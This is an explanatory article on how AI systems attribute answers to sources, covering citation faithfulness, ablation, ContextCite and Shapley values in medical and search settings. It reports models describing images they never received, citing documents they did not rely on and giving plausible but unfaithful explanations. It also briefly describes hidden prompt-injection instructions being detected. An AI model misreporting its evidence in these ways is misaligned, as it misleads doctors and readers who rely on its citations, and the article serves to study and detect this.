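# How AI systems can report the evidence they used and detect missing or conflicting inputs

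## What it means for an AI system to use evidence and report it

AI systems answer questions using several kinds of material at once, such as a document the user pastes in, a photograph, web search results and what the system learned in training. The answer rarely shows which of these it came from. A chatbot can attach a link to a sentence it generated from its training, and a medical system can describe a scan it never received. Researchers in natural language processing, explainable AI and medical imaging have developed methods to make systems report the evidence behind an answer and to detect missing or contradictory evidence.

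An *input* is anything a person or program gives the system for a task. A *modality* is a kind of input, such as text, image or audio. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and produces text. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can output without being given any document. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### One patient, three inputs

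Suppose a patient comes to a clinic with a cough. The doctor gives an AI assistant a chest X-ray, a clinical note and a blood test, and asks for a diagnosis. The X-ray shows a white patch low in the right lung, a colleague has written in the note that the patient has had a fever for four days, and the white-cell count is high. The assistant correctly answers "pneumonia". Because all three inputs are present and agree, the doctor has little reason to ask which of them produced the answer.

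Now suppose the X-ray fails to upload. A fever and a high white-cell count fit pneumonia, but they also fit many other infections. A careful assistant would point out that no image arrived, then give a provisional opinion or ask for the file. Many models describe the X-ray anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images that had not been provided. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time.

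An AI system may also receive an X-ray that shows a white patch and a note that describes clear lungs. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) lists ordinary ways for this to happen: the note is out of date or belongs to another patient, a summary contains a mistake, or a preliminary draft is included with the final record. Two inputs, or an input and parametric knowledge, are in *conflict* when they cannot both be right about the question asked. Lungs can change in a month, so a month-old note and today's X-ray conflict only over what the lungs look like today. *MC-CXR* divides the handling of such a case into four abilities: recognising the evidence in the image, reading the note, noticing that the two disagree, and deciding which should settle the answer. A failure at any of the four can produce the same wrong diagnosis.

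The hardest situation to spot is one in which all the inputs are present and consistent, but the colleague has written "probably pneumonia" at the end of the note and the assistant would have given the same answer from the note alone. The doctor may well take that answer as a second reading of the X-ray, when it only repeats the colleague's opinion.

Real models behave in both of these ways. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays with text from the medical record, asking whether each case was normal or abnormal. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was right 83% of the time with image and text together, 83% with the text alone and 67% with the image alone. When the researchers swapped in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy against the X-ray fell to 18%.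 Instructing the model to put the image first made no meaningful difference. The text alone was evidently enough to get most answers right, so following it worked well until the text was wrong, and nobody could have seen this weakness from the 83% score. Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Misleading notes pulled both away from diagnoses they had got right from the image.

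### Support and reliance

A source *supports* a claim if the source, read on its own, backs the claim, and a model *relies* on a source if the source affected the model's answer. If the note alone would have been enough for the assistant to answer "pneumonia", the X-ray supports the diagnosis even though the assistant did not rely on it. If the note is wrong and the assistant follows it, the assistant relies on a source that supports a false claim.

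Checking whether a source supports a statement is different from checking whether the model relied on that source. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, describe an intuitive test for support, taken from earlier work: a source supports a statement if a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [statement]." Anyone with the source and the statement can apply this test. Reliance depends on how the model arrived at the answer, which can't be learned from reading the source. To check it, someone has to change the source and run the model again, or look inside the model.

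People most often mistake support for reliance when they look at citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", retrieves a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The document supports the answer, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then picked a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*. The reader sees the same answer and citation either way. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Most earlier evaluations checked only for support.

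A reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital can check the cited document, even if the system did not use it to produce the answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) argues that a passage that agrees with a claim cannot confirm it unless the passage produced the claim, which seems too strong. Whether the system relied on a document matters for other purposes. The doctor needs to know this to judge whether the assistant's answer counts as a separate reading of the X-ray, and an engineer needs to know it to predict what will happen when the document changes.

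Parametric knowledge, meaning the facts stored in a model's parameters, is always another possible source of an answer. But a model that has stored a fact does not necessarily use it. Abbas and colleagues found that when a document contradicted a fact one small model had stored, the model usually followed the document.

The word *attribution* covers both relations in the literature, which causes much confusion. Worledge and colleagues trace this to two research communities. People who build citation systems use the word for finding a source that supports the output (corroborative attribution), while people who study the influence of training data use it for finding a source that affected the output (contributive attribution). Strictly, attributing an answer means assigning all or part of it to the inputs it came from, which is a claim about reliance. *ProvenAI* (2026), a framework for tracing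 evidence in generated answers, independently scores whether the answer is correct, whether the cited documents are the ones that should support it, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

### Faithfulness, ablation and abstention

An assistant can also explain its answer in words, for example, by saying "I based this on the white patch in the right lung." In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. The sentence about the white patch is plausible because a radiologist would reason the same way, but it is unfaithful if the answer came from the note.

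Asking doctors to rate explanations therefore cannot settle whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already understood the model would not need an explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) adds that language models are a particular concern because training on human text and human feedback makes them good at giving explanations that sound right, but not similarly good at giving faithful ones.

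Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there is always some input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs.

The basic way to test whether a system used an input is *ablation*, which means removing or masking the input and observing how the answer changes. Suppose an assistant diagnoses pneumonia and cites a white patch on an X-ray. If its answer changes to "I cannot tell" when the X-ray is removed, the image mattered. If the answer stays the same, the claim that the diagnosis relied on the white patch needs further support. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) uses the term *behavioural faithfulness* for agreement between a model's account of its inputs and what it does when those inputs change.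 The paper makes no claim about the model's internal computation. It also describes an especially dangerous outcome, the *silent sufficiency failure*, in which a model states that its inputs are enough but changes its answer when the missing input is restored.

One weakness of removing the image is that a model may treat its absence as a special case. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), one model that did use X-rays refused all questions about whether a finding was present once the image was removed, which reveals little about how it answers when it has an image. The researchers therefore also swapped in another patient's X-ray, with either the same finding or the opposite one, and left the question unchanged. A model that reads the image should keep its answer if the finding is the same and change it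 if the finding is the opposite. The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes whatever it received, but still scored 59.7% on questions about whether a finding was present because the correct answer to most of them was yes.

Sometimes the right response to a gap is to give no diagnosis. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the inputs do not settle the question. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses the word more broadly, for any refusal to answer, and describes a spectrum that includes partial abstention, where a model declines and then offers a guess. After a failed upload, a response between a diagnosis and a refusal may serve the doctor best. The assistant could say that the X-ray did not arrive, that the other results suggest an infection, and that it needs the image to say more. *False abstention* is the error of declining when the inputs do settle the question, such as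 refusing to read out the white-cell count because the X-ray is missing.

### Redundant, unique and joint evidence

How much a missing input matters depends on what information the other inputs contain. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this with partial information decomposition, a tool from information theory. Redundant evidence is information that several inputs each contain. If an X-ray shows a white patch and a radiologist's report describes the same patch, either one is enough to learn of the patch. Unique evidence is in only one input, such as a white-cell count that appears only in the blood test. Joint evidence, which the literature calls synergy, appears only when inputs are combined. For example, a doctor needs both last week's X-ray and today's to tell whether the patch is growing.

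Write X₁ and X₂ for two inputs and Y for the correct answer, and let I(X; Y) be the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. With R for redundant information, U₁ and U₂ for unique information and S for synergy, the parts add up as follows:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

These three equations have four unknowns, so they do not determine the split. Liang and colleagues therefore add a rule. They consider every probability distribution that preserves how each input alone relates to the answer, while letting the relationship between the two inputs vary. They define synergy as the information in the real data minus the smallest amount in any of those distributions.

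The clearest example of synergy is the logical operation XOR, which works like a staircase lamp with a switch on each floor. The lamp is on when the switches are in different positions. Knowing the position of one switch gives zero bits of information about the lamp, and knowing both gives one bit, so S = 1 and the other parts are zero. Most tasks combine several of these parts. If the answer is yes only when two independent coin flips both come up heads, there are about 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The redundancy arises because tails on either coin rules out a yes. In VQA 2.0, a benchmark of questions about pictures, Liang and colleagues estimated that synergy made up 75% of the information, as one would expect when the question is useless without the picture.

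In models that Liang and colleagues trained, the accuracy lost when an input was missing rose with the unique information the model had drawn from it (a correlation of 0.8). When there was almost no unique information, the loss correlated with synergy and had practically no relation to redundancy.

Redundancy is therefore a safeguard, but it also hides which inputs the system relied on. If the note and the X-ray are each enough for the diagnosis, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher who removes one input at a time could conclude that neither mattered. Redundancy also makes many conflicts detectable, since two inputs can contradict each other only where they bear on the same question. If only the blood test reports the white-cell count, nothing else in the patient's file could expose a mistake in it.

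### Why an answer carries no label of its source

A typical vision-language model receives all of its inputs as one sequence of *tokens*, the small units, often pieces of words, in which it processes text. Software splits the doctor's question and the note into tokens and converts each into a list of numbers. An image encoder, a network trained on pictures, cuts the X-ray into patches and converts them into lists of the same length, which join the sequence. If a tool fetches the blood test from the hospital's database, the result is added as text. Markers may show where an image starts or a tool result ends, but they are tokens as well. The model passes the whole sequence through its layers, which mix information between positions, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The influence of the X-ray, the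 note and the trained parameters is by then mixed together in the same numbers, and the token for "pneumonia" is identical whichever of them was decisive. A phrase such as "according to the X-ray" comes from the same process as the diagnosis, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will appear or be true. Some designs feed images in through separate layers, but their output is still plain text. Abbas and colleagues found that once a passage is in the prompt, claims from memory and claims from the passage also look alike in the output probabilities. They did not test the model's internal states, which might contain more information about the source.

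The label therefore has to come from additional methods. These methods must report which inputs an answer came from, in a form that somebody can check. They must also detect when the X-ray is missing or the note contradicts it, and keep the system reliable when inputs that normally agree stop agreeing, so that a wrong note does not lead to a wrong diagnosis.

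## How language models cite sources, and when the citation is not the real source

The most familiar label of this kind is a citation, a number or link after a sentence that points to a document. Systems that cite usually work by *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG): a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three ways of producing citations. The model can write them together with the answer, it can select evidence first and write only from that, or a program can look for sources after the answer is written.

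### Three ways to produce a citation

A model that cites as it writes receives the question, some numbered passages and an instruction to mark each statement with the numbers of the passages that support it. This needs only one run of the model, so it is fast and takes little compute, but the model can omit a citation or point to the wrong passage. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, the first benchmark for scoring such citations automatically. On one set of factual questions, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT gave citations that fully supported 73.6% of its statements. On "how" and "why" questions, even the best models they tested lacked full citation support about half the time.

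The strongest newer models seldom omit citation markers. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models gave a citation for a clinical claim, and how often they gave a quotation that passed a word-for-word check. Under the narrowest rule for pairing citations with claims, GPT-5.4 gave a citation for 99.8% of its claims and a passing quotation for 98.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reached 62.9% and 50.1%. A word-for-word match rules out an invented quotation, but the quotation may still not support the claim.

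Another approach is to select the evidence before writing the answer. The model picks the pieces it needs from the passages, and a second step writes the answer from those pieces, so each sentence has known evidence from the start. This takes several model calls per answer, and Buchmann and Gurevych left these methods out of their experiments because they are complex and slow. The writing step also has to be limited to the selected evidence. Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for RAG, predicts which documents it will cite before it writes, but its answer can cite different ones. Wallat and colleagues compared the predicted and actual citations in about 1,430 answers. The model cited every document it had predicted in 820 of them, only some in 522 and nothing in 76. Even if software deleted everything outside the selection, the model could still fill a gap from parametric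 knowledge.

Citations can be added to any text after it is written. A search program looks for a passage that matches each statement in the finished answer and adds a link to it, leaving the wording unchanged. An ordinary search program needs little computation, while versions that use a language model to find or check the matches need more. Because the search starts after the model has finished, the citations don't show what the model used to write the answer. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, though they can still support the answer.

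How well citing after writing works depends on the search. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the closest of 100 passages to each statement. The answers were almost as accurate as those written with passages in view, but the citations fully supported only 26.7% of the statements. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, got better results from citing after writing when they used Llama-3.1-8B with a method that retrieves, attaches and verifies sources in rounds. On the ALCE questions, it found 75% of the reference sources, against 37% for the most elaborate method that cites while writing. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but found only 27% of the reference sources, against 74%. Giving the model retrieved passages made a large difference with either timing.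 On FEVER, for example, it raised the accuracy of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

### Scoring whether the source supports the claim

Gao and colleagues score citations with an *entailment model*, a model trained to judge whether one text, taken as true, establishes another. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that are fully supported, meaning that their cited passages, joined together, entail them. A statement with no citation scores zero. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant and attached to a fully supported statement. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the statement on its own and the other cited passages entail the statement without it.

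Suppose an assistant makes three claims about Berlin and cites four passages.

| Claim | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | A, which states this | 1 | A: 1 |
| Parliament voted in 1991 to move the government there from Bonn. | B, which states this, and C, which is about nightlife | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| Berlin has about 3.7 million inhabitants and is the largest city in the EU. | D, which gives only the population | 0 | D: 0 |

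Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, because the passages support two of the three claims. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, because two of the four citations earn their place. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) ≈ 0.57

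The result depends heavily on how the rule treats partial support. *Reading Citations from Attention* takes citations from a model's internal attention values instead of its text. It uses a newer scheme that gives half a point of recall for partial support and accepts any citation that backs part of a claim. Under this scheme, the third claim scores 0.5 and passage D counts as relevant, so the same answer gets a recall of 0.83, a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.79. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related flaw in the older rule. If one passage supports a whole sentence and another supports half of it, the rule marks the second as redundant, though a reader might well want both.

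Entailment models also make mistakes. Buchmann and Gurevych cite earlier work in which the accuracy of automatic evaluators fell to about 50% on complex cases. These scores also measure only whether a source supports a claim, not whether the model relied on that source.

### Correct answers with incomplete citations

A low citation score can mean that the answer was wrong, so no source could have supported it. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish this case from *citation failure*, where the answer is right but the citations don't cover the evidence for it. Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a model gives the date and cites only the second document, the reader still has to find out that Kinshasa is the capital.

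One benchmark uses questions whose correct answers and necessary documents are known in advance, so scoring doesn't require an entailment model. Each of the 18 models tested received about 20 documents with each question. The main measure is the share of the necessary documents that a model cites, counting only the questions it answered correctly.

When one document was enough to answer a question, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. This held even for yes-or-no questions, where the answer does not appear word for word in the document. Models did worse on questions that required a chain of facts. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two to four steps, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary documents for its correct answers, GPT-5 Mini 80.5% and Llama-3.3-70B 49.1%. Models generally cited too few documents, usually including the one that contained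 the final answer but missing those that led to it.

A second comparison suggests that when one document states the answer, models tend to cite that document and omit other evidence. Some questions were about the time between two events, which neither document stated, so the model had to compute it. Most models cited the evidence more completely for these questions than for two-step questions whose answer appeared in one of the documents.

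The proposed remedy, CITENTION, gives each document three kinds of score: the probability that the model would cite it, the model's internal attention to it, and how well a search program matches it to the question and answer. It then uses a weighted sum of these scores to choose which documents to cite. The search program helps most with documents for the early steps of a chain, because they often share words with the question. Across six open models and all the datasets, the combination improved on the models' own citations by at least 5% in relative terms on average. CITENTION needs training data to set the weights and access to the model's internals, which users of closed models such as GPT-5.2 do not have. The researchers also fixed the number of documents to cite for each question, which a deployed system would have to work out.

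### Testing whether the model relied on the source it cites

To detect post-rationalization, as in the example of Germany's capital, Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant additions to the documents should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters, with 1,444 real user questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset and five Wikipedia passages for each. The test has four steps:

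1. The model answers and cites. To the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites two passages.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, typically about four tokens, to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. In one case they added "Carl Weathers" to an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its prompt.
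4. If the same words reappear in the answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for them.

In the Nixon case, the model cited the name at the end of a speech alongside the two original passages. That name doesn't show who played whom, so the citation apparently came from matching words.

The study's most quoted figure, from its abstract, is that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. It comes from 476 cases in which the researchers altered a relevant but uncited passage and the model repeated its original words. In 273 of these, the model cited the altered passage. The researchers discarded another 226 cases because the words did not reappear. The 57% therefore measures how often the model cited planted text, and the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that misstate the source could be higher or lower. Some of the 273 citations may have been partly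 justified, because the model reproduced the statement in up to 21% of cases when it received only the altered passage, compared with 30% to 43% with passages it had originally cited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Results for both models on NaturalQuestions were as follows:

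| Passage with the planted words | Command R+ (Wallat and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B (Khan and Bhuyan) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant but uncited | 273 of 476 (57%) | 52 of 371 (14%) |
| From an unrelated question | 116 of 936 (12%) | 40 of 371 (11%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 290 of 525 (55%) | 9 of 69 (13%) |

The gap does not show that the smaller model cites more faithfully, because the two tests differed. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so their model could cite the altered passage only by replacing the original. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan also kept the cases in which the planted words did not reappear.

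A later study added a control that the original lacked by running the model without the planted words to measure how often it cited the passage anyway. For relevant but uncited passages, this rate is zero by construction, because they are chosen from passages the model did not cite. With the planted words, the model cited such passages 9.1% and 14.8% of the time on two other Wikipedia-based datasets and 2.9% of the time on one drawn from web text. This fivefold difference between datasets for a single model is a good reason not to quote any of these numbers as the error rate of AI citations. None of the models tested is a leading system of 2026.

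Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. One agent did slightly worse on the web dataset. The agents worked from fixed passages, so the result may not hold when they run their own searches.

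Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of these tests. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the words of the answer, so a model that cited it could have been following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this reading fits.

Abbas and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by replacing the true value in every passage that contains it. A model that still gives the true value must have taken it from memory, and any passage it cites for that value either contradicts it or omits it. In the four tested models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same rate as claims from the passages. Answers from memory were a minority, 35 to 70 per model against 224 to 417 from the passages, but their citations looked no different. A reader who opened the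 cited passage would notice the mismatch in this test, but there would be no mismatch if the model's memory and the passage agreed.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a partial explanation from inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, then swapped internal values between the two runs to find which ones controlled the citation. An important signal was whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive parts. They conclude that the decision to cite can run beside the production of the answer, which would explain why a few matching words can move a citation and leave the answer alone. This is one small model on short factual questions, so the mechanism may differ elsewhere.

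Researchers also disagree about whether a model should cite a document for a fact it has stored. Buchmann and Gurevych want it to cite a supporting document, because the reader needs something to check. Wallat and colleagues would have it leave the citation out or name "model memory" as the source. The same citation would therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. A system needs two labels to report both where the reader can check a claim and where the model got it, because a single bracketed number can't show both.

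### How citations affect readers' trust

Most readers never open the sources a chatbot cites. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either valid, meaning the top web search results for the answer, or random links from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. Even the valid links were found after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the citations raised trust in answers that were not based on the cited sources.

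In the study's regression, having citations added 0.39 points, but making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of only about 0.13. The researchers counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over it to see the address, which doesn't show that they read the page. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. They placed less trust in the answers they checked, but this is a correlation, and they may have checked because they already had doubts.

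Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. They showed answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and vaccines, with or without reference links. Links raised trust in the answer and willingness to share it, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree, and it was significant for only three of the nine topics when each was analyzed separately. Participants who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results. Across the AI conditions, however, participants who trusted the answers more clicked more but spent less time on them, so a click is weak evidence that someone compared the source with the answer.

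## Measuring which inputs changed an answer

Researchers can change a model's inputs and measure how the answer changes, instead of relying on the citations the model writes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named this task *context attribution*. Its goal is to score how much each part of the supplied material contributed to a statement.

### Leave-one-out ablation

The simplest method removes one input at a time. The researcher keeps the answer that the model has already given, divides the material into sources (documents, sentences or single words) and computes a score for each source i:

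score of i = log P(answer | all sources) − log P(answer | all sources except i)

P is the probability the model assigns to that exact answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. One pass over the prompt and the finished answer gives the probability of every token, so the model doesn't have to write the answer again.

Suppose the assistant in the pneumonia example gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.80 when it has the X-ray, the note and the blood test. The probability falls to 0.20 without the note and to 0.78 without the X-ray. With natural logarithms, the note scores 1.39 and the X-ray 0.03. Comparing probabilities can also detect changes that don't alter the wording of the answer. For example, if removing the blood test lowered the probability to 0.55, the assistant would still answer "pneumonia".

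Abbas and colleagues point out that closed frontier models do not expose the probabilities this requires. Without those probabilities, a tester can compare accuracy over many questions, as Restrepo and colleagues did with GPT-5 and chest X-rays.

Leave-one-out needs one run per source, so it takes a lot of computation for long documents. The Wikipedia articles in one of the ContextCite test sets had 166 sentences on average and up to 872. AttriBoT, a method from 2025, saves time by reusing computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, testing groups of passages before single ones, and using a smaller model in place of the large one.

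In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm computes how the result would change if many tokens were weakened in random combinations. It uses these responses to estimate the effect of deleting each token, and actually deletes only the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. To keep the errors proportional to a small number ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε runs, and no algorithm of this type can do fundamentally better. The guarantee assumes that interactions among many tokens fade quickly, which Liaw and colleagues call stability. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it computes derivatives. The experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters.

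### Fitting a simple model to random ablations

ContextCite removes many sources at once and works out afterwards which of them mattered. It has five steps:

1. Split the material into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset by keeping each source with probability 1/2. Write vᵢ = 1 if source i stays and vᵢ = 0 if it goes.
3. Run the model with only that subset and record the probability p of the original answer. Convert it to the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and therefore suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1.
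4. Repeat this, typically 32 times or more, and fit the linear model b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d to the recorded logits.
5. Read off each weight wᵢ as the score of source i.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of the d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log(d), so doubling the length of a document adds few runs. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from 98 sentences. With 32 ablations, the method found two sentences that were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

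Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores could predict the effect of removing random subsets of sources. On three datasets of questions and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. However, no method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single source whose removal matters most, because leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing each source.

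The scores can also expose an attack. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in a document, the planted text had the highest score more than 95% of the time, although one test set had only twenty cases. The planted text sometimes ranked lower when it changed only a detail of the answer. For example, one hidden instruction made the model mention the wrong type of pool game in an otherwise normal answer about a player.

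ContextCite can miss indirect influence. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the first sentence. ContextCite holds that sentence fixed, so removing the document that gives the birth year may barely affect the probability of the age.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

Leave-one-out measures the effect of an input when all the others are present. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly, averages the effect over every order in which the inputs could arrive. For p inputs, the value of input j is:

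φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the result when the model has only the inputs in S. The result can be accuracy over a test set or the probability of one answer. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

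Two inputs can be ordered in only two ways. Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions is 0.25 with neither input, 0.70 with the text alone, 0.60 with the image alone and 0.95 with both.

| Order | Gain from text | Gain from image |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 |
| Image first | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 | 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.40 | 0.30 |

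The two values add up to 0.70, the whole gain over guessing. Leave-one-out assigns 0.35 to the text and 0.25 to the image, which leaves 0.10 of the gain unassigned because the two inputs' contributions partly overlap.

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) lists the properties that make Shapley values attractive. The values add up to the total gain, two inputs that contribute equally get equal values, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and values from several games can be averaged. The drawback is that computing them exactly for p inputs takes 2ᵖ runs, one for each combination of inputs. Three inputs require only 8 runs, but 30 require more than a billion, so researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of combinations.

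### When either input would be enough

An answer is *overdetermined* when either of two inputs alone would have produced it. Suppose accuracy is 0.25 with neither input and 0.95 with the text, the image or both. Leave-one-out gives each input 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input comes first adds 0.70 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.70 + 0) / 2 = 0.35.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of losing one input while keeping the other. An engineer planning for failed uploads needs that number, and a zero means the model can tolerate that loss. The Shapley value measures how much of the total gain to credit to each input. A zero would be misleading there, because it would imply that the model could do without both inputs. Neither number shows which input the model used when it had both.

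A Shapley value on its own also hides how the inputs work together. In each of the following cases, both inputs get 0.35:

| Case | Neither | Text alone | Image alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Each adds its own part | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Both are needed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

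These cases correspond to redundant, unique and joint evidence. When both inputs are needed, the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.40, twice the total gain from having both inputs. With only two inputs, reporting all four accuracies is best.

GPT-5's accuracy on chest X-rays was 83% with or without the image and 67% with the image alone. If we assume 50% accuracy with no input, as with a coin flip, the Shapley value is 8.5 percentage points for the image and 24.5 for the text. The image gets some credit even though its leave-one-out score is zero.

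Copies of the same passage cause similar trouble in search results, where ten websites may repeat one news report. Leave-one-out gives all ten a score near zero. ContextCite keeps each passage half the time, so one copy makes a difference only when the other nine are missing. That happens on average once in 512 random subsets, so it would probably never happen in 32 ablations. Shapley values would give each copy a tenth of the credit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail in such cases and suggest holding back a few ablations to check its predictions. Grouping the copies and removing them together is a more direct remedy.

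Redundancy can also cause errors when systems use these scores to distinguish information in the documents from parametric knowledge, which the model acquired in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that turns leave-one-out scores into labels. The rule sets negative scores to zero and computes each passage's share of the total. With k passages, a passage counts as used if its share is at least 1/k. Otherwise, the rule attributes its content mainly to parametric knowledge. Under this rule, two passages that state the same fact could both be labeled as parametric knowledge, even if the model's answer drew the fact from them.

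### How much vision-language models use images

Parcalabescu and Frank used Shapley values to compare the influence of text and images in four vision-language models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters. They treated every text token and image patch as an input and estimated its effect on the probability of each output token. They added up the absolute values separately for the text and the image and expressed each sum as a share of the total. To keep the comparison fair, they cut the image into about as many patches as there were text tokens.

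The following table gives the image's share on 100 questions from the VQA benchmark, with the text accounting for the rest. The models generated explanations either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning before answering.

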